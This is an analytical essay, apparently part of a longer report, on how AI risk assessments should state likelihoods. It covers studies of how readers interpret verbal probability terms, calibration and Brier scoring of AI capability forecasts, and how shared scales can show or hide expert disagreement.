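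The same pattern appeared around the world. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study by Budescu and three colleagues, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table of definitions available or with the official range beside each term. In every sample, they put the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the great majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

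Printing the ranges roughly doubled the share of estimates that fell within the official limits for the extreme terms, from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Even so, more than 60% of readers who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave a figure outside that range. Some may have reported their own view of the climate instead of what the term was meant to convey. The format may also have contributed, because "greater than 90%" gives only one end of the range. In other experiments, readers stayed closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends, as in "66–100%".

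Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with the American scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Their 924 participants, just over half of them in Australia, read eight statements from American intelligence reports in one of four formats. The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, divided by the whole span that the two ranges cover. If a reader gives 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5–20%, they share 10 points out of a span of 19, so the score is 53%. A narrow range can score low even when it is entirely within the official one. An answer of 10–15%, for example, scores only 33%.

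| Where readers could find the numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when they pointed at the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the readers who had the link or the pop-up box used it, and those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Even among those who used these aids, the average overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the box. A definitions table at the front of an assessment therefore mostly helps its authors agree on what they mean, and readers need the number in the sentence itself.

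The pull towards the middle was also weaker in this study, and for some terms it was reversed. Readers put "likely" at 73% on average, above the 67.5% midpoint of the American range. So part of readers' apparent timidity about extreme terms comes from where the IPCC set its ranges. A 2021 review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found an average of 84% for "very likely", which is below the IPCC's range but well within the American one. Readers' averages vary between studies, though, and in one of Budescu's earlier climate surveys the average for "likely" was only 54%.

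If readers won't learn the definitions, authors could define the terms to match how readers already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) proposes scales built this way. Budescu reports a test in which limits derived from an American sample were applied to the answers of Australian and British readers. About 40% of these readers' interpretations fitted the new limits, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Printing the IPCC's ranges in the text gives a gain of about the same size.

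Some of the gain comes from using a wider range for "very likely", which is easier to match but conveys less. Everyday usage is also a poor guide to very small probabilities. Readers in the health review put "rare" at 10% on average, whereas on European medicine leaflets it means no more than 1 in 1,000. A panel won't find two ordinary words that distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

Research on usage does not guarantee a good choice of words either. The UK government states that the terms in its probability yardstick match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. In early 2026, Adam Kucharski published the answers of more than 5,000 people to an online quiz about 19 phrases. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility", the yardstick's term for 40% to just under 50%, had the widest spread of answers. Participants chose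 to take the quiz and saw the phrases without context, so the result may not apply exactly to readers of a briefing. Still, it is a bad sign for a phrase so close to "serious possibility", which misled Kent's readers.

None of these experiments used statements about AI, and they tested members of the public, not ministers or their officials. Officials may do somewhat better. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people with stronger number skills kept closer to the official ranges, but the correlation was only 0.25.

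### Severe outcomes, negative words and translation

Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, found that people choose and interpret probability words differently for mild and severe events. A forecaster might call a hurricane "likely" and a light snowfall "possible" when both have the same chance of occurring. Listeners who expect this will take "likely" to mean a lower probability when it describes a hurricane. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports.

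The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner later found the opposite effect in experiments where people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. The two results are compatible, because readers may both fear a severe outcome and suspect the writer of exaggeration, and either reaction could be stronger. An AI panel can't tell in advance which it will be for its readers. If it called both a wave of scams and an engineered pandemic "unlikely", readers could easily infer different odds for each, even though the panel meant the same. Readers would rely less on the word if the panel gave the likelihood as a number and described the severity in a separate sentence.

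Even without this effect, readers agree less about what low-probability terms mean than about high-probability ones. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Most statements about AI catastrophes would need the low-probability terms.

"Unlikely" can also suggest that something won't happen at all. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which people were asked to name an outcome that fitted a given phrase. Given "unlikely" or "unlikely [20% chance]", they tended to pick outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it. Given "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers fell about evenly on both sides of the correct one. People seem to be influenced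 most by the first part of the phrase, which is a reason to put the number before the word. In the American test, however, the brackets that worked well came after the word, and nobody tried the reverse order.

Translation is another source of error. *Lost in translation*, by Harris, Corner and colleagues, compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's terms. British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings. Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more, and also varied more from one reader to another. Differences among English speakers are small by comparison. In Kucharski's data, Americans' estimates for the same phrase were only about 1.03 times as high as Britons'.

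A translated assessment can convey different odds to readers in Beijing and London even if the translation is good. In Budescu's multinational study, readers of different languages interpreted likelihood terms more similarly when they also saw the numerical ranges. This is probably the strongest argument for printing numbers in a report meant for governments, because a percentage needs no translation. The panel should also agree on the equivalent terms in each language before drafting starts, or translators working on different chapters may translate "likely" differently.

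### Whether numbers claim too much

Many authors avoid numbers because they fear looking more certain than they are. The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would make them look too precise. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments objects more strongly in The Cipher Brief. He argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour in steps of five percentage points, as ICD 203 asks analysts to do, and adds that very few of the assessments he has handled used the scale.

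ICD 203 requires less precision than the complaint implies, since an analyst only has to choose among seven bands, four of which are at least 15 points wide. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of similar events can reliably tell apart nine to twelve levels of probability, though people asked for verbal terms tend to come up with only five or six. Coarse bands can therefore discard real information and make forecasts less accurate. The complaint is fairer as a description of how people usually estimate. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of ten and nearly a third ended in five, so a published figure of 63% would probably be more precise than most people can judge without a calculation.

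Intelligence agencies have tried stating likelihood in numbers. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in which it printed the probability that a judgement was valid in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA. A Canadian intelligence unit printed scores out of ten beside its verbal terms from 2004 to 2011. Its staff resisted the numbers at first, especially percentages, which looked like the result of a scientific measurement. Barnes, who promoted the change, reported that staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. He was assessing his own reform, but his account suggests that such resistance can fade.

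The best reply to the objection is that a probability can be given as a range. A team that can't choose between 55% and 80% can write "55–80%", which shows how imprecise its judgement is. "Likely" is just as imprecise, but each reader has to guess the range it covers.

In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges for "very likely", averaging 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the word but fitting the numbers to each finding, so that one finding might be reported as "likely (66–85%)" and another as "likely (80–90%)". The IPCC's scale would label both "likely" without showing the difference.

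Authors who give a range should state what it represents. "20–60%" might mean that each member of the team is unsure, that half of them say 20% and the other half 60%, or that several models gave different results, and a reader would respond differently to each. Numbers can also be badly wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, notes that people's numerical judgements are often overconfident. But writing "very likely" instead of a number would hardly make a team less overconfident, and it would make the team's mistake harder to find.

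Words have another disadvantage when readers consult more than one report. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who receive two numerical forecasts of 60% tend to stay near 60%, whereas people who hear "likely" from two advisers conclude that the event is "very likely". Greater confidence is sometimes correct. If an event starts at even odds and two advisers each reach 60% from entirely separate evidence, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If they have read the same studies, the answer stays at 60%. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel share a chair and much of their evidence, so a government that reads "likely" in both learns little from the second report but may become much more confident.

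### Choosing a form, or giving no likelihood

For most AI findings that can carry a likelihood, the evidence favours giving a range with both ends shown, followed by a word from a single published scale, for example "a 5–20% chance (very unlikely)". The American bands are a sensible starting point because they don't overlap and are closer than the IPCC's to what readers take "very likely" to mean. Below 5%, drafters should give only the numbers, because the American term "almost no chance" poorly describes a 1 in 30 risk of disaster. "Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30" also makes it easy for readers to see that the risk is real. Phrases that readers interpret very differently, such as "realistic possibility", are best left out.

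The scale should have one word for each band. ODNI lets analysts use either of two sets of terms, such as "likely" or "probable", but strongly discourages mixing the sets in one document, because readers may look for a difference that isn't there. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating both the chance that an outcome happens and the chance that it doesn't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. For an AI safeguard, this would mean giving both the chance that it fails and the chance that it holds.

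Authors need to define an event as carefully as they choose its probability. In the Illinois experiment, readers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The sentences differed in other ways, but Budescu and colleagues think the vagueness of the first may have affected how people read the probability. They advise authors to reserve probabilities mainly for events they can define clearly. Authors should not assign a likelihood to "AI will cause serious harm to critical infrastructure" until they have decided what counts as serious, which infrastructure they mean and by what date the harm would occur.

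Even for a well-defined event, authors may not know enough to state a likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues base what authors should report on how much they know about a quantity. If nobody can tell whether it will rise or fall, authors should give only the terms for evidence and agreement, and explain what would push it each way. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is probably such a question at present. If authors know the direction of a change but not its size, or can only give an order of magnitude, they may assign a confidence level but not a likelihood. They can state a likelihood once they can give a range for the quantity or a probability for the event. If they have a full distribution, as forecasters do for AI's electricity use, they should publish its percentiles, including the extremes.

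A team could use these rules as an excuse never to give a likelihood, so that it can never be wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A drafter who leaves out a likelihood should state what evidence is missing, such as a count of attempted attacks or a test on current models, and whether anyone could obtain it before the next edition.

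## Checking stated confidence against what happened

If a team gives a likelihood for a well-defined event, others can later compare it with what happened. AI assessments contain few such likelihoods, but several expert forecasts, including one that the International AI Safety Report relied on, can now be checked. In most of the forecasts about what AI can do, the experts expected slower progress than occurred.

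### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, an analyst collects many forecasts, groups them by stated probability, and works out how often the events in each group happened. The test is looser for verbal terms. Events rated "likely" on the IPCC's scale, for example, should have happened at least 66% of the time.

The groups need to be large. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, four to nine could easily happen. With a hundred events, the range is roughly 61 to 79. Readers of an assessment with a dozen "likely" findings might therefore be unable to tell from a single edition that it is poorly calibrated.

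Good calibration doesn't make forecasts informative, so analysts usually calculate a Brier score too. For one event, this is the square of the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

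*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

The formula also shows how much a vague word can worsen the score. Suppose the true chance is 70% and a report uses "likely", which means 66–100% on the IPCC's scale. Reading it as the midpoint, 83%, adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to an expected score of 0.21, which makes it 8% worse. Reading it as 73%, the average in the study by Wintle and colleagues, adds less than 0.001. The effect depends on how each reader interprets the word, which is another reason to print the number.

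### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much precision improves forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts were percentages that 1,832 volunteers gave between 2011 and 2015 in answer to 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

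Friedman and colleagues rounded each percentage to the midpoint of a band and recalculated the Brier scores. They used two bands to represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Three bands represented low, moderate and high confidence, which intelligence analysts often treat as if they were probabilities. They also tried seven equal bands and the seven unequal bands of ODNI's scale. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score.

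| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | ODNI's seven bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 12% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 49% | 18% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6% |

The figures for superforecasters look extreme partly because their scores were already close to zero. Rounding to three bands turns a forecast of 2% into 16.7%. If the event doesn't happen, the score rises from 0.0004 to 0.028, about seventy times as much, though both scores are good. The median increases for superforecasters were smaller, at 142% for two bands and 55% for three. Even so, the best forecasters lost the most, because rounding removed distinctions they could make reliably.

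Using ODNI's probability bands reduces accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters, so a panel that adopted them would lose little. For superforecasters, the bands also did much better than bands of equal width, evidently because ODNI's are narrow at the two ends. This matters for AI catastrophes, where a government may respond differently to a 2% risk than to a 12% risk. A panel that used three confidence levels instead of probabilities would lose far more accuracy.

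All the forecasters in this study gave numbers, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done if they had thought in words from the start. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, whereas AI assessments often look years ahead. The result held for both shorter and longer periods within the data, but it may not hold for forecasts about 2040.

Professional analysts can be well calibrated too. Friedman and colleagues cite a large 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes of forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports, which they describe as surprisingly well calibrated. Barnes had promoted numerical estimates there and so had an interest in the result, but a comparison with outcomes is hard to bias. Such studies depend on numbers, because if an analyst writes "high confidence", nobody can tell whether she meant 70% or 90%, or whether she did better than a colleague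 who wrote "80%".

### The FrontierMath forecast

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI models a 50% chance of reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on questions from FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics problems. In July, the United Nations panel reported that the best score had already reached 88%.

Readers can check the forecast against the United Nations panel's figure because both cover Tiers 1 to 3 of the test. The forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and colleagues call its problems "undergraduate-level", which suggests an easier set than the one the United Nations panel used, but only the easiest quarter are near that level. Half need serious graduate-level knowledge, and the remaining quarter need an expert in the relevant specialty.

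They may refer to different versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs the test, announced in May 2026 on its web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1-3 and removed five, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The United Nations panel doesn't say which version its 88% comes from. It is probably the corrected one, because a model could hardly score that high on a test with so many faulty problems.

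The experts, however, were forecasting scores on the problems as they stood in April 2025. Under the rules set by Murphy and colleagues, if the problems change, the organisers should have models tested on the original set. If a correct answer to a faulty problem counts as wrong, even a perfect model might score only about two thirds on that set, below the 75% threshold. The organisers can instead ask outside experts to settle the question. But errors in the test could still lead to a forecast being officially judged too fast when everyone would call it too slow.

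If we accept the corrected scores, the experts' central forecasts were too low. This alone is weak evidence of poor calibration, since outcomes should exceed a median forecast half the time. The forecast, as Bengio and colleagues printed it, also can't get a bad score, because a 50% chance scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The timing is stronger evidence. The forecast of 55% was for the end of 2027, and models had reached 88% about a year and a half earlier. An expert whose median was 55% must have thought models were much less likely than not to reach 88% by the end of 2027. A reader would need the upper part of the expert's forecast to judge how large a surprise this was. Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, but Bengio and colleagues reported only the medians.

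The 50% is the median of the experts' separate median forecasts, not a probability they agreed on. For 2030, 23% of the experts had median forecasts of at least 90%, so the outcome was no surprise to them.

One very surprising result may show that the experts misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics, but it can't show whether their 70% forecasts on other subjects come true 70% of the time. Several misses on mathematics tests would add less evidence than they appear to, because one cause, such as a better training method, could produce them all.

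### Other AI forecasts with known outcomes

Other forecasts from the same period help show whether FrontierMath was a fluke. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by experts, superforecasters, company leaders and himself with what happened by October 2026. The table combines some of his results with results from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assess *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that they helped create.

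| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Somewhat too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
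| Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054 | September 2026 | Far too slow |
| *AI 2027*: its measurable predictions for 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% | Too fast |
| Most forecasters: no large effects on economic output or employment yet | None so far | Right |

Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do but were right that the wider economy would take longer to change. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so the table is not a fair sample. He also reports that one of his own forecasts was too low. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says this was partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that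 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, can be given a proper Brier score. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, on 20 November.

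The median forecast of 60% therefore scores 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, which scores less than 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which scores more than 0.49. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%, which scores 0.86. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 7% should happen only about one time in fourteen, so this miss is more informative than an outcome that merely exceeds a median. It is still a single event, with much the same cause as the FrontierMath miss.

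Public predictions by company leaders are harder to score because they usually come without probabilities. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. It counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human, both by the end of 2025. The site chooses the loudest claims, which are probably bolder than average. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

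A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the length of software tasks AI could complete kept doubling every seven months, AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027. Going from half an hour to three hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or 18 months, so AI would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027. Models reached it about a year earlier. Progress had sped up, so the condition failed and the forecast was not wrong. But a planner who read it as an unconditional forecast would have been unprepared, so authors should also give the probability that the condition holds.

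### Findings that nobody can score soon

Unlike these forecasts, most findings in an AI risk assessment can't be checked against an event on a particular date. One example is the claim that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. The closest available check is whether later and better studies support the claim, which is how Gartlehner and colleagues tested GRADE's grades. This could take years, and by then people may be using very different tools.

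Another substitute is to score forecasters against what experts say later. Where no reliable data exist, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask their panel for its best estimate when the question closes. They also asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. This lets them score questions that are otherwise too vague, but it rewards people for predicting their colleagues' answers, even if the whole panel makes the same mistake.

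Estimates of rare catastrophes are even harder to check. Suppose one team puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the first team is right and 74% if the second is, so such a decade would only slightly favour the first team. Precautions make the comparison harder, because a government that believes the 3% figure may prevent the disaster, which would make the warning look exaggerated.

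The Brier score is also a poor guide to such small probabilities. If the true chance is 1% and a team says 0.1%, it has understated the danger tenfold, but the error adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to its expected penalty. Saying 83% when the true chance is 70% adds about 200 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the 83% error adds less than four times as much as the tenfold one. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score for their main results because the logarithmic score is infinite when something forecast at 0% happens, and 19% of their forecasts were 0% or 100%. For catastrophes, a severe penalty for false certainty seems an advantage.

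Scoring rules need outcomes, however, and some findings have none. For those findings, "calibrated language" can only mean that authors use each term consistently. Consistency lets readers compare findings, but "defined terms" would be a more accurate name for it. A panel's good record on test scores and company revenue would offer only slight reassurance about its estimates for pandemics or loss of control, because the evidence and the possible errors are different.

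### Review dates

A review date is a deadline for the authors to re-examine a finding and renew, change or withdraw it. Murphy and colleagues began their surveys in June 2025, so the FrontierMath forecast was already months old when it appeared in the International AI Safety Report. Anyone who opened that report in September 2026 would have read that AI had even odds of scoring 55% by 2027, although the best score was already 94%. A review date would have warned readers to look for a newer forecast, though it wouldn't have improved this one.

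As with GRADE ratings, it would be safer to name a trigger for review as well as a date, for example "review by August 2026, or as soon as any model scores 55%". For a finding that can't be scored, the trigger might be a new model clearly more capable than those studied, or the removal of a safeguard the finding depended on. The authors would then have to decide whether the old evidence still applied.

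Authors should keep the old forecast on record beside its outcome. If they replaced it, nobody could assess their calibration over several editions. The United Nations panel intends to update its report during the year, which would give it an early chance to start such a record. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat some questions every year, so readers can see how much experts change their minds after a wrong forecast. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he saw where earlier ones had gone wrong.

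### Language models as raters

Frequent reviews would take a lot of expert time. Language models could help if they gave findings the same confidence levels as experts. In the test by Lacombe and colleagues, GPT-4 matched just under half of the IPCC authors' ratings. Language models tended to overrate sentences that the IPCC had rated low or medium confidence, which is a serious fault in a tool for spotting weak evidence. But GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

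A new test should use findings that experts rated after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model may remember the answers. A second group of experts should rate the same findings independently. If the two groups agreed on only 60% of them, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match either group much more often than that. Even a perfect match would show only that the model could imitate the experts, including their mistakes. For findings that later events will prove true or false, it would be better to ask the model for its own probabilities and score them alongside the experts' using the Brier score.

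## When a common scale shows disagreement and when it hides it

If two experts use "unlikely" differently, a shared definition will let them see whether they disagree about the risk, but it won't settle the disagreement if they do. If a panel must choose one word for the whole group, readers may never learn that its members disagreed widely.

### What experts disagree about

Kent's board members disagreed about what a probability phrase meant, and a fixed scale can correct that kind of disagreement. Disagreement about what the name of an event covers can cause just as much trouble. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They called an outcome catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities,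 the experts put the probability of such an outcome by 2030 at 21.5% on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who saw these results and the other survey's under the heading "catastrophic risk from AI" would think the two groups of experts disagreed almost completely. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, although the surveys also asked different experts and averaged their answers differently.

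Experts who agree on what the terms mean may still interpret a study differently, for instance because only one of them thinks its result would hold outside the laboratory. They may disagree about what counts as evidence, such as whether a theoretical argument does. Or they may have had different expectations before they saw any evidence.

Experts who interpret new evidence identically can still disagree because they started with different expectations. Suppose one expert starts at 2% and another at 40%, and both think an experiment's result is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each should then double their odds that the danger is real. The first expert goes from 2:98 to 4:98, or about 4%, and the second from 40:60 to 80:60, or about 57%. The gap between them has grown from 38 percentage points to 53, even though they agree about the experiment. To reach 40%, the first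 expert would need evidence about 33 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) estimates how common different kinds of disagreement are in public debate. The study used language models to split what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

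A glossary wouldn't resolve the dispute between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts. A disagreement about definitions here means a disagreement about concepts such as control or intelligence. The data might not capture two guests who meant different odds by "unlikely", so the 4% doesn't measure how much a probability scale could help. But it suggests that most of the dispute over existential risk would remain however much the vocabulary improved.

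Definitions seem to matter more in the debate about AI and human relationships than in the one about existential risk. Only about a quarter of the pairs of opposing conclusions about relationships contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about existential risk. The other pairs about relationships were compatible, so a panel should first check that its members are answering the same question.

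### Ten experts and one word

Suppose five experts on a panel of ten put the chance of some AI disaster at 2% and the other five put it at 40%. The mean is 21%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. That word hides a twentyfold gap, and half the panel would not have chosen it, because 40% is "about as likely as not" on the same scale.

The 21% is still a sensible probability to use if a reader trusts all ten experts equally and has to make a single bet, just as 50% was for the coin of unknown bias.

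The choice of average can also change which term applies. The geometric mean of the ten estimates is √(0.02 × 0.40), or about 9%, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The median is 21%, but only because the panel is evenly split. It becomes 40% if one of the experts who said 2% misses the meeting, and 2% if one who said 40% does. The mean would move only to 23% or 19%.

A real survey shows the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites one from 2023 in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An IPCC author would therefore write "very unlikely" for the median and "unlikely" for the mean. The answers may also depend on how the question is framed, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting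 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different framings produce substantially different results in expert surveys.

A panel can report a range instead of a single number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and may have stars on three more. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a decision-maker may need both figures. The die illustrates ignorance, which is a different problem from disagreement, but the ten experts' estimates could also be reported as a range, "2–40%". That range is more informative than 21% only if the panel adds that the experts fall into two camps, with nobody in the middle.

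Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' full ranges of expectations into one pooled distribution. Across their questions, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. The pooled distribution can't show this split, because ten people who are all very unsure can produce the same curve as ten who are each sure of a different answer. A panel that publishes a pooled distribution should therefore publish the two percentages too.

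### Ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report

A group's estimate may also leave out the part that its members can't agree on. In the summary of their 2007 report, the IPCC's physical scientists projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 cm by 2100. The range came from models and covered mainly the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the slow response of the ice sheets. It left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica into the sea, which the models couldn't reproduce. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

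Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, suggested that reticence was keeping scientists from warning the public about a potentially large rise in sea level. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. They thought policymakers would become attached to the numbers in the summary and overlook more extreme possibilities.

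The long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* show why the numbers were worrying. The 2007 summary acknowledged that ice sheets might contribute more, but its range for sea-level rise was narrower than the previous assessment's and had a lower upper limit. The models could not fully explain how much the sea had already risen, yet anyone who compared the two ranges would have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried. The previous summary had also given a figure for West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100, but the new one didn't mention West Antarctica.

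Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that West Antarctica was left out because the authors couldn't agree on it. They pointed out that the authors could have surveyed experts or used observations instead of relying on models. They also recalled the early assessments of the ozone layer, whose authors generally played down chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

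According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter in *Science* the following January defended the IPCC and accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of several misleading statements. It objected to their suggestion that a premature push for consensus had led the physical scientists to understate the risk.

The defenders had a point. The summary called its range "model-based" and acknowledged that the ice sheets might add more, and the chapters explained the limits of the models. Authors who can't estimate something shouldn't invent a number for it, and leaving it out doesn't prove that they suppressed a minority view. Oppenheimer and colleagues offered no direct evidence of the authors' motives, at least for West Antarctica. But their complaint about the effect on readers holds regardless of motive. A planner who has to decide the height of a sea wall will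 use 59 cm, because it's hard to work out how much height to add from a caveat without a number.

A scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* made a broader version of the complaint, that groups seeking consensus tend to leave out what their members disagree about. He said these disagreements may be the most important part because the largest changes could come from them. *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* mentions a separate charge by Beatty and Moore, that assessments driven by consensus conceal legitimate disagreement. An assessment could do this without being too cautious, for example by hiding the views of people who expected less harm.

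Attaching "medium confidence" to the projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm would not have solved the problem, because it would have applied only to what the models covered. Rapid ice flow needed a separate finding, with its own low confidence rating and some indication of how much it might add. An AI panel would face the same choice if it could forecast test scores but not whether AI systems will resist control.

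### What eight weeks of discussion changed

In the sea-level dispute, outsiders had to guess why something was left out. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a disagreement directly in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population or economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

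Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists in the subject. The eleven worried participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

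| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

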